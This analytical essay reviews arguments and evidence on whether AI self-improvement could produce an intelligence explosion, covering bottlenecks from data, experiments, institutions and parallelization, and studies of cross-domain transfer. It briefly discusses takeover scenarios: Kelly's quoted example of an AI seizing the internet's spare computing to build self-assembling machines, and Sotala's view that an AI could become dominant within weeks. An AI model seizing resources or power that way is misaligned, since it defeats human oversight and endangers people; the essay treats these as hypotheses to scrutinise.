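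The threshold is just as uncertain. Estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold, for the initial training of small models, to tenfold, for all improvements together. The threshold rises to about 42% at 1.5-fold growth and falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate, at tenfold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. If total effort grew ninefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold would rise to about 31%.

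Outside estimates differ too. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, but the figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that less than a doubling would be enough. In a note METR (2026) published in July, two of the paper's contributors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

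### When acceleration becomes an explosion

If the elasticities never changed, passing the threshold would lead to infinite growth in a finite time. With s + ab fixed at 1.1, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before, so if the first takes a year, infinitely many fit into about 15 years. Economists usually write such growth as dA/dt = kA^r, which behaves this way whenever r is greater than one.

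The Oxford researcher Toby Ord thinks the formula makes explosions look too easy. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the counterexample dA/dt = A log A, where A eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite at all times. Its doubling times shrink roughly in the pattern 12, 6, 4 and 3 months. Such growth could occur if each AI researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers. Ord admits that few formulas produce growth that is faster than exponential but not explosive.

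Ord's more important point is that each cycle of the self-improvement loop takes time. He compares it to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres apart. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps. In AI, each step may last months, and Ord calls this length the generation time.

Suppose that each generation takes six months and adds the square of current capability. Starting from 10, capability grows to 110, then to 12,210, then to about 149 million. This is extremely fast, but capability is still finite after ten years, because there have been only 20 generations and each added a finite amount. If generation time has a minimum, no rate of improvement can make capability infinite in a finite time.

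Ord proves that an explosion requires both that capability grow without limit and that generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite and there is no explosion, however much each generation adds to capability. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years, an explosion arrives after about 100 years, even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to capability.

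Real generation times probably have a minimum. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but designing a better way to train the model takes months, and replacing today's chip-making machines takes decades. The quick changes affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so Ord expects their gains to run out unless the slower changes happen too. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up while AI shortened the generation time, settle into a fast but steady exponential once that time reached its minimum, and finally level off. This could be dangerous even without an explosion, because AI research running at ten times its former speed would make a decade of progress every year.

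In Ord's analysis, one measure of AI can go to infinity while another stays finite. For example, as a system's reliability approaches 100%, the average time between its failures goes to infinity, but the system has only become perfect at the tasks it was already doing. An explosion in narrow capability could likewise solve the problems in its own field and leave other fields little changed. Ord thinks that today's kind of AI, even with unlimited computing power, might not become skilled at work whose results no program can rate.

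Measurements taken during the growth cannot settle whether an intelligence explosion has begun. Ord writes that an elasticity above one over some range is only weak evidence for an explosion, because the outcome depends on the whole future course of the growth. An elasticity below one is likewise only weak evidence against an explosion, so the gap between 9% and 15% is little help in predicting what happens after the next few models. Ord told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

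### Reed's argument about practice

The equations allow broad capability to fall behind but do not explain why it would. Reed (2026) gives a reason in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but doubts that a data centre full of brilliant AIs, largely cut off from the economy, would then cure Alzheimer's disease or learn to manage a huge company.

Reed argues that most skills take practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most kinds of work. Often the data do not exist anywhere and simulations cannot create them, so AI must do the work in the real world, which is slow and expensive. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. An isolated AI could improve only against tests, and it might approach superintelligence on them while failing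 at the work they are meant to measure.

To support the claim about practice, Reed points to how AI companies now add skills to their models. They buy training environments, which are artificial tasks that reward a model for success. Mechanize, a company that builds them, says each one takes one engineer a week and is meant to fix one observed failure. Reed thinks nobody would need to fix failures one at a time if skills spread easily from task to task. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a company might buy these environments for their quick results even if thousands of them together would produce a more general skill. Reed acknowledges that Mechanize seems to expect such a skill to emerge.

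Reed's claim about data rests on the difference between records of work and writing about work. The internet holds an enormous amount of code, which is what programmers produce, but for most other jobs it holds descriptions, commentary and advice. Training an AI on these is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Claude, for instance, can write convincing advice about the card game Dominion but does not play it especially well. Reed guesses that without the internet, teaching AI to code as well as it does now would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he believes most other occupations still lack comparable data.

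The distinction is less sharp than Reed's examples suggest. Contracts, court filings and company accounts are also work itself rather than descriptions of work, and Reed makes an exception for some legal work, marketing and communications, which AI companies do in-house. His argument hardly applies to mathematics, because a proof is the finished work and a proof checker lets an AI practise as much as needed.

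### Learning from fewer examples

The usual reply is that AI could learn from far less data. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Davidson of Forethought expects automated researchers to find a way to do this fairly quickly, because human brains prove that one exists. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed vastly more practice. Davidson thinks an AI that could quickly pick up law, video games and drug prediction would have mastered learning itself, so it could enter a new field without starting from scratch.

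Reed answers that even a thousandfold improvement is useless where there are no data to learn from. He also doubts that AI has become much better at learning from each example, because he thinks most of the gains came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on both sides. One analysis attributes most algorithmic progress to data. Another finds that better algorithms mostly let AI learn more from the same data, which would mean that data need not become a bottleneck.

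Multiplying by zero is a fair description of only some fields. More often there is a little data, or people could pay to produce some. Suppose an AI needs 10,000 attempts to learn to run a restaurant, and each attempt takes a year, which makes learning this way impractical. If a better algorithm cut the number to 100, a company could open 100 restaurants and the AI could learn the task in a year. Reed would still be right that the AI had to learn outside the data centre, but the delay would be short. If each attempt had to build on the one before, the same 100 attempts would take a century. How much the need for real-world practice slows AI down therefore depends on whether the attempts can happen in parallel, which Reed does not examine closely.

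### Simulated practice and learning on the job

Simulation is the other obvious solution. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, mastered chess after four hours of playing against itself. Transformer contrasts this with self-driving cars. Their developers also used simulated practice, but the cars still took decades because safety limits how quickly developers can test them on real roads.

Reed has two objections to simulation. The first is that an AI that has never done a job cannot tell whether its simulation of the job is accurate, so it cannot tell whether it is improving. He notes that even in coding, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular test. The second, which comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that much of the information about what customers want comes into existence only when millions of people make choices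 in a market, so even a clever simulator could not work it out beforehand.

The second objection applies very unevenly to the four goals. It is strongest for wealth, which depends on what people will pay for. It hardly applies to a protein or a molecular machine, which behaves the same whether or not anyone has observed it. A simulation of either may still be wrong, but the cause would be missing measurements or too little computing power, and an AI could work on both.

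Automated researchers might invent an algorithm that lets an AI learn unfamiliar jobs as it goes, as people do, so that it needs no practice in advance. Reed doubts that they could recognise a good one, because to choose between two learning algorithms they would need to test them on a varied set of real problems, which the data centre lacks.

Davidson's argument is weaker here. Researchers can keep a whole subject out of a model's training, then let the model study it and measure how fast it learns. Davidson expects that a small sample of human tasks would be enough to check that a learning algorithm works in general. But such a test is convincing only if the withheld subjects resemble the ones that matter. An algorithm that quickly learns tax law from books might still learn little from a hospital ward, where much of what it needs to learn is not written down and results take months to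 arrive.

### Buying the data

Companies can also pay people to produce the missing data. AI companies' spending on outside data has grown to billions of dollars a year, according to Transformer, and Davidson is confident that "the market economy will find a way." Reed expects money to help more slowly. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he thinks training could begin only after months of recording. The first attempt would then fail, and researchers would have to learn how to use this new kind of data. He expects many such delays to add several years to the process.

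Part of the shortage is of experts. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for AI companies. One of its projects trains models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. This requires experts in attacking AI systems, and the company can hire only so many. He warns that rushing the work produces "slop". Higher pay can attract experts from other jobs, but training new ones takes years. Some data also take a fixed time to produce, however much a company spends, such as data on how a drug affects aging in people.

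Reed allows that AI companies might build their own factories or take over one industry after another to give their models the practice they need. He thinks this supports his view because it would tie the pace of AI progress to the pace of ordinary business. But AI companies already sell their models to businesses in many industries, which gives them a way to collect data on real work before anyone fully automates AI research. How much they can learn depends on whether customers agree to share their data, and Reed advises those who hold valuable data to use the bargaining power this gives them. The work also changes as AI takes over parts of it, so a model trained on this year's data may not learn the tasks that remain next year.

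## The view that experiments, people and institutions set the pace

Reed doubts how much an AI could learn inside a data centre. Other critics expect slow progress even from an AI with every relevant skill, because they think a lack of intelligence is rarely what limits progress. They expect cures and economic growth to be delayed mainly by the time experiments take, by measurements nobody has made, and by the need for other people to agree.

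### Thinkism

The technology writer Kevin Kelly called the opposite belief, that intelligence alone can solve problems, "thinkism" in a 2008 essay of that title on his blog, The Technium. He was arguing against a scenario in which a new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, learns to design proteins, and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later it receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine, which can build more advanced ones.

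Kelly thought that AI smarter than people would probably arrive. He imagined someone recognising it on 12 February 2045 and predicted that "not much" would happen the next day. The AI could read every paper on ageing and still not know how a cell ages, because the papers don't contain the answer. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. The AI could run a simulated cell quickly, but researchers would have to check the simulation against real cells, which live at their normal speed.

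The claim about physicists goes too far, because old data sometimes contain answers that nobody has noticed, as the long delay before anyone used CRISPR to edit genes suggests. Also, once researchers have shown that a simulated cell behaves like a real one, they can run it a million times without waiting to repeat all the checks, at least for questions similar to those they tested.

In a later essay, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, Kelly adds imagination and persistence to what a scientist needs besides intelligence. Sometimes the scientist who succeeds is the one who keeps repeating an experiment until it works. This adds little support to his argument because an AI might have both qualities. Data and experience of the world are more plausible examples of things thinking cannot replace.

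### Time, measurement and permission

Kelly's examples mix two limits, and he hardly mentions a third. The first is that some steps take time because they must happen in sequence, such as breeding ten generations of mice. The second is that some facts are missing only because nobody has measured them. A collider takes years to build, but it can then settle many questions quickly, and a government that wants more measurements can pay for more equipment. The third is that many projects need permission or cooperation, which a single vote might provide overnight or opponents might withhold for decades.

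An invented example shows how the three differ. One of 1,000 barrels in a cellar is contaminated, and a drop from it takes a year to spoil a bottle of good wine. Testing the barrels one at a time could take centuries. A rich owner could test them all in a year by preparing 1,000 bottles, one for each barrel. A clever owner could finish in the same time with only ten bottles. She numbers the barrels in binary, with ten digits each, and adds a drop to the first bottle from every barrel whose first digit is 1, to the second from every barrel whose second digit is 1, and so on. After a year, the spoiled bottles show which digits of the bad barrel's number are 1, and the rest are 0.

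A clever design reduces the number of bottles needed from 1,000 to 10, but the test still takes a year. No design could work with nine bottles, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish at most 512 barrels. And if someone else owns the cellar, the test can't begin until the owner agrees.

### Why inventions spread slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan emphasize permission and cooperation most. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They count both of those as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

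Kapoor and Narayanan divide the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms start using the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. Self-improvement directly speeds up only the invention of methods, so they think their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

The main historical example for this view is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they rearranged their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained people. They learned to do this through experiments across many industries.

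Some of those 40 years went into working out how to design a good electric factory, which a cleverer designer might have done faster. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* suggests two other replies while examining the essay's assumptions. AI may be flexible enough to fit into existing workplaces, whereas earlier technologies required workplaces to change. And firms that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, may outcompete firms that follow them.

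Kapoor and Narayanan also expect AI to need testing in real use. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The example supports both sides, because real use exposed a mistake that more careful thinking could have caught beforehand. They also argue that an AI may have to learn tacit knowledge separately in each workplace, which would be harder to avoid.

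Kapoor and Narayanan think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers rapidly scale up experiments on people and organisations, so their argument is partly a recommendation. Second Thoughts reduces the essay to two claims, that there is no quick path to AI general enough to break the historical pattern and that people will choose to keep humans in charge. But a government in a hurry could decide not to keep humans in charge.

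In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, the two don't think recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because an AI cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. They also thought that AI developers were nowhere close to achieving recursive self-improvement. That judgment looks much weaker now that METR has estimated that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. In a footnote, the two concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if developers do achieve recursive self-improvement.

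Slow adoption is the biggest obstacle when the goal is to make a whole economy richer, because millions of firms have to change. It matters little in mathematics, since a proof is correct whether or not anyone uses it. A single firm trying to get rich may even benefit if other firms are slow to adopt.

### When ideas are not what is missing

Ruxandra Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics and works on the rules for testing medicines, argues for this view from recent experience. *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (Teslo, 2026) begins with housing. Builders have known for decades how to make better homes, yet homes cost more than ever, which she blames on a lack of political will.

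An employee of an AI laboratory told her over dinner that AI would soon be "hyperpersuasive". If he is right, getting permission is another problem that intelligence can solve. Kapoor and Narayanan predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Winning over residents who oppose new housing might require that, since some of them are protecting the value of their homes. They could also use AI to argue back. But an AI might design a deal that pays them enough to agree, so that nobody has to act against their own interests.

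Teslo treats scientific progress as a rough stand-in for intelligence and asks whether more of it has produced more drugs. Biologists' tools have become far more powerful, yet for decades each dollar of research produced fewer new drugs. In *Clinic-in-the-Loop*, she writes that the inflation-adjusted cost of a new drug has doubled about every nine years since the 1950s, a trend called Eroom's law.

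The trend doesn't explain why better science was not enough. Drug companies may have found the easiest drugs first, or regulators may have demanded more evidence. Teslo notes that the decline seems to have eased in the past decade. She attributes this partly to better predictions from genetics and partly to a shift towards cancers and rare diseases, where approval is often easier.

Teslo's clearest case is a baby known as KJ, whom doctors saved with a gene-editing treatment made for him alone. She says the scientists know all they need to treat the next child but can't easily do it because manufacturing costs too much. Regulation accounts for part of that cost. AI might invent a cheaper manufacturing process, but regulators would still have to accept it.

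### How much faster thinking helps

A short formula shows how much these limits matter. Suppose a project takes one year, and people spend a share p of that time thinking. If AI makes the thinking s times as fast and changes nothing else, the project takes (1 − p) + p/s years. The total speed-up is therefore

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. It also limits the speedup to sixfold for the program in which AI could improve only 50 of the 60 minutes. The shares in this table are invented.

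| Share of time spent thinking (p) | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if thinking is 100 times as fast | Speed-up if thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6.9 times | 17 times | 20 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 1.22 times | 1.25 times | 1.25 times |

When thinking takes up only a fifth of the time, the overall speed-up is nearly the same whether AI makes thinking ten times or a million times as fast. But small errors in estimating the share matter a great deal when thinking takes up nearly all of the time. With thinking 100 times as fast, a share of 95% gives an overall speed-up of about 17 times, while 99% gives about 50. Two people who agree on how much AI will speed up thinking, and that mathematics is almost all thought, could therefore still expect very different rates of progress in mathematics.

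The formula measures calendar time rather than hours of work. If a biologist plans the next experiment while her cells grow, the planning doesn't lengthen the project, so an AI that did it instantly wouldn't shorten the project.

### When better thinking replaces experiments

The formula's weak point is its assumption that AI changes nothing except the speed of thinking. Better ideas could also reduce the number of experiments. If they cut the remaining work by a factor of r, the total speed-up becomes

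1 / ((1 − p)/r + p/s).

In the project where thinking takes only 20% of the time, making the thinking 100 times as fast makes the whole project about 1.25 times as fast. Cutting the time for the other work to a quarter, without speeding up the thinking, makes the project 2.5 times as fast. Doing both makes it about five times as fast. For projects like this, an AI's judgment about which experiments to run matters far more than its speed. Amodei's optimism about biology depends heavily on a large r, since he expects AI to find ways around slow experiments.

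An AI could raise r by designing tests better, as the clever owner did with her ten bottles. It could also replace a slow test with a fast one. If a chemist found a substance in the wine that revealed the contaminant within an hour, nobody would need to wait a year for the result. But someone would first have to show that the substance predicted spoilage, which would itself take a year. A simulation would need the same kind of check before it could replace a slow test.

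Choosing experiments well also requires data. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo points out that AI needs data from human trials to design better drugs, so repeated rounds of design and testing can go only as fast as the trials. In that case r would start small and grow as results came in.

### How far expertise depends on data

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), the AI researcher Kaj Sotala looked for evidence on this in studies of human experts. He describes expertise as a store of mental patterns that experts use to tell what matters in a situation and what will happen next. People build these patterns by acting or predicting and then finding out whether they were right.

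This explains why experience helps in some professions and not in others. Weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges become very good with experience, but court judges, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists often do little better than novices. A weather forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day and soon learns whether it was right, while an intelligence analyst faces a different problem each time and may never find out. Some subjects, such as politics decades ahead, may be too chaotic for anyone to master.

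So far this supports Kelly, but Sotala also found evidence that better thinking gets more out of the same facts. In a forecasting tournament, the best participants had no special knowledge of most of the subjects, yet they beat professional analysts who could read classified reports. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants' forecasts 100 days ahead. Sotala sees no reason why more intelligence should stop helping at exactly the human level. Kapoor and Narayanan, however, think trained people already forecast world events about as well as the available information allows.

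An expert can also get feedback without acting. Chess players spend more time studying published games, guessing each move and then checking it, than playing opponents. Sotala expects AI to learn about people in a similar way from the huge amount of conversation recorded online. Reed's complaint that the internet mostly describes work largely doesn't apply to these recordings, because they are examples of the activity itself.

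Sotala concludes that needing to interact with the world would not necessarily slow an AI's learning much, and that AI could plausibly become a dominant power within days or weeks. But his argument is about whether an AI could gain power at all, and an AI seeking power can choose the easiest subjects. He says it could master mathematics and software security largely from existing material, but would probably need new experiments for physics. An AI trying to cure Alzheimer's disease cannot choose an easier subject, and if the facts it needs are not in any archive, neither method of learning from records will supply them.

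### Dividing the work

Even where thinking is the scarce input, running more copies of an AI may add little useful thinking. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026, published by Epoch AI) compares research with manufacturing. A second identical factory doubles output, but a second research team that does the same work as the first only repeats its discoveries, which is nearly worthless. More researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

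Standard growth models allow each doubling of researchers to bring less than a doubling of progress, but they set no limit on how fast enough researchers could advance a technology in a given period. Trammell finds this implausible. However many of today's engineers joined a robot factory, they could not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements. He therefore adds a ceiling:

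useful research effort = the smaller of R and P,

where R is the research effort available and P is the amount that current tools and methods can divide, coordinate and recombine. Software that lets many AI agents work as a team raises P.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the number of AI workers could grow 25-fold a year. Suppose R grows at that rate, P triples each year, and they start out equal. After two years there would be 625 times as many AI researchers, but only nine times as much useful effort.

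Whether this delays an intelligence explosion depends on how fast P grows. If P keeps up with R, the usual models still hold. If P grows more slowly than R but faster than the technology the researchers are improving, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If P grows only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress won't keep accelerating. If algorithms have improved more slowly than research effort has grown, the loop doesn't explode in the usual models or in Trammell's. If they have improved faster, that still doesn't prove an explosion will follow, because the outcome also depends on P.

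AI research has two obstacles of this kind. First, experiments have serial depth, meaning that some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but shortening a single run takes faster chips or better methods. Second, researchers must learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work. They also can't try every possible model, because even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possibilities.

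Copies of an AI should be easier to coordinate than people, because they start with the same knowledge and can share their records instantly. But they also tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied, and says AI can also speed up research in ways other than adding more copies, such as improving each copy's judgment. He still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion, and that a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of dividing their work.

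Hardly anyone has measured how fast P can grow. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training NanoGPT faster, for the same length of time. Researchers could then see at what group size extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools. METR's NanoGPT run doesn't measure this because METR varied how much a single agent spent, rather than how many agents worked at once.

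## Do gains in one domain carry over to others?

A larger workforce of AI researchers helps a hospital or a shop only if the AI also becomes good at medicine or retail. Yudkowsky and Davidson expect these abilities to come with skill at AI research, while Hanson and Reed expect AI to learn them one field at a time. Researchers call it transfer when training or progress in one domain improves performance in another, and they have measured it in several experiments, mostly on small models.

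### Skills and methods

A single training run may improve several skills at once, which is transfer of skill. Or researchers may find a better way to learn and apply it to one field after another, which is transfer of method. A student who memorises chess openings gets no better at French. But if she discovers that she remembers most when she reviews things just before forgetting them, she can learn French vocabulary faster too, though she still has to study the words.

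Training a model on mathematics and testing it on law shows only whether skill transfers. Even if the law score doesn't change, the same training method might still work well on legal problems. This matters for self-improvement because AI research produces learning methods, which might work in other fields even if skill at AI research is useless there.

At least one method has already spread in this way. In 2024, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek published GRPO, a method they had used to train a model for mathematics. The model attempts the same problem several times, and a program scores the attempts. Training then makes the model more likely to answer in the ways that scored above the group's average. The method isn't specific to mathematics, and other researchers now use it or close variants for code, medical questions and office work. Each new field still needs its own problems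 and a way to score the answers, and Reed expects these to be in short supply.

### Training on one subject at a time

The most direct test of whether skills transfer is *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained three copies of a small model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and receives a reward for correct answers. Each copy practised on 40,000 problems, with all other settings the same. One copy had mathematics problems, another had coding problems, and the third had questions that required knowledge of other subjects. The researchers then tested all three on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code, medicine, law, finance and fact-checking.

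Training on mathematics improved coding, and training on coding improved mathematics, but neither reliably helped with law, finance or medicine. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the kind of reasoning involved, since mathematics and code proceed by exact steps in a precise notation, while a legal question may require weighing conflicting evidence in a long document. Training on knowledge subjects such as law helped with mathematics and code, but gains in one such subject spread poorly to the others. The general pattern held when the researchers used a different training algorithm, trained for twice as long, or started from a different model.

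The experiment also gives some evidence that the training method transfers across domains. The same algorithm with the same settings improved performance on whichever kind of problem the researchers used for training, though the resulting skill often did not carry over to other kinds.

Hu and colleagues also compared 18 publicly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others. One coding model gained 30 points in coding and lost 23 in other subjects. If the average weights every model equally, excluding that model would reduce the average loss to about 2 points.

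A fall in the score means that training damaged something the model could already do, which is a different problem from a new skill failing to carry over. A test score shows only the combined effect of the damage and any gains that carry over. For example, a model's score might hardly move if it learned to reason more carefully about law but lost some of its ability to recall the law.

### Imitation and trial and error

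How much a model forgets depends heavily on how it is trained. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 open models that were good at mathematics. Those trained by reinforcement learning kept or extended their other abilities much more consistently than those trained by imitation, which often got worse at tasks that needed little reasoning.

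To check that the training method was responsible, the researchers trained one model in both ways on the same math problems. The model had 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. For imitation, it learned to reproduce a larger model's worked solutions. For reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and was rewarded when the final answer was right.

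| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Coding | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Planning | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Medicine | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| Tasks with little reasoning (average of four tests) | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

Huan and colleagues examined the models' internals to find the reason. Reinforcement learning changed the model's internal representations less than imitation did, and it mostly changed the probability of logical words such as "But" and "So". Imitation also changed the probability of many words unrelated to the mathematics. This fits how the two methods work, because imitation pushes a model towards another model's wording, while reinforcement learning only makes some of the model's own answers more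 likely.

The results look like strong evidence for transfer, but part of the gain probably has a simpler explanation. The model had not yet had the usual training in how to answer questions, so it may often have failed to give its answer in a usable form. Any training that rewards finished answers would correct that. The model scored only 10% on a test of conversation about a text, which is strangely low given that it could answer over 40% of graduate-level science questions. The largest jump, in planning, also started from a very low score. The average of the other three reasoning tests rose from 36.6% to 46.2%.

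The models that Hu and colleagues studied could already answer questions, which may be why their gains carried over less to other domains. The two experiments agree that gains in mathematics carry over more to coding than to medicine. In Huan and colleagues' model, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the coding score by 10.9 points and the medical score by only 2.6.

Measures of transfer can also overstate it. Huan and colleagues divide the average relative gain in other subjects by the average relative gain in mathematics. A second version trained by imitation scored 742% on this measure, although it became worse at both coding and medicine. The score was high because the model had hardly improved at mathematics, so the divisor was small, and because its planning score had risen more than sixfold.

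### From office work to code

A more recent experiment tested agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model on 363 tasks involving things like spreadsheets, documents, calendars and web browsing. None of the tasks was software engineering. The model first imitated successful attempts by a stronger model, then practised by reinforcement learning.

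On 40 similar tasks kept out of training, the model's success rate rose from 10% to 27.5%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software projects, it rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. It also rose slightly on a test of work in a computer terminal, from 44.9% to 47.7%, but the training tasks had included some terminal work. The gain in software engineering was only about a third as large, in percentage points, as the gain on the kind of task the model was trained on.

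The researchers also compared how the model worked before and after training. On 731 software tasks, the trained model ran a formal test in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%. It added about 112 lines of code per task, down from 416, and looked up the same information less often. In a marketing task, the original model calculated a conversion rate by dividing clicks by store visits, which gave rates above 100%. The trained model worked out that the clicks came first and divided visits by clicks.

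These are habits of careful work, such as checking a result before handing it in, and they would also be useful in a laboratory or an accounts office, but they do not provide knowledge of chemistry or tax. The evidence is also thin, because Mehta and colleagues did only one full training run and did not test whether the gains were statistically significant. They work for Surge AI, a company that sells training data and would benefit from evidence that such data has wide effects. *KLong* (2026), another study of training agents for very long tasks, found similarly modest gains, including a rise from 60.8% to 62.8% on an easier test of software engineering.

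### Small models and new ones

All these models are small or old by today's standards. The three copies that Hu and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters each. AI companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, but one with the 10 trillion parameters in Trammell's example would be more than 6,000 times as large. Hu and colleagues chose most of their 18 public models from those available in April 2025. A small model has less capacity, so learning one subject may make it lose some of what it knew about another. A larger model may find more that different subjects have in common. If either is true, these experiments understate transfer in current models.

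Results from the newest models hint at wider transfer, but they don't come from controlled tests. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scored 64.9% on a benchmark for controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for its predecessor. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Anthropic says the model controls physical robots better even on tasks it has never explicitly trained on. It may still have trained on other robot tasks. Without a version trained on no robot tasks for comparison, outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from better coding or vision.

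In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing), Ethan Mollick describes asking the same model to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for doing this. The model read the code of two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to use the lights and the knob, and wrote six games on its first attempt. The device was unfamiliar, but the task depended mostly on reading and writing code.

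### One number for capability

People who expect broad transfer can point out that a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on most others. Epoch AI ranked models on each of a set of benchmarks and compared the rankings. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means they rank the models in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

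Because scores move together so closely, a single number can summarise them fairly well. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. On the paper's original scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 3, they would score about 18% and 84%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once, which makes it possible to compare two models that have never been tested on the same benchmark.

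Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models. They rated each model with a single number mainly for simplicity, and they acknowledge that it cannot capture everything a model can do. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that tests images and geography, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. The researchers call this weak evidence that companies train for different things.

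### Why scores can rise together without transfer

Psychologists see a similar pattern in people's test scores and call it general intelligence, or *g*. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the term describes correlations between abilities, not just how many abilities someone has. A correlation does not show why the abilities go together.

Suppose a company trains a new model every year. Each time, it buys more legal data, which raises the law score by ten points, and more chemistry data, which raises the chemistry score by ten points. Neither kind of data affects the score in the other subject. After three years, its models have scored 40, 50 and 60 in both subjects, so the law and chemistry scores are perfectly correlated even though no transfer has taken place.

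Real companies behave much like this one because their customers want models that can do many things. Newer models also use more computing power and better data across the board. Epoch AI warns that its correlations are higher for benchmarks that cover models from many years, because a 2025 model will outscore a 2019 model on almost any test.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two imaginary worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on every task, so a company that raises it improves its model at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, and companies improve each one separately. Self-improvement could spread quickly in the deep world, but in the contingent world, AIs that got better at AI research would still have to collect data and run training for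 every other job.

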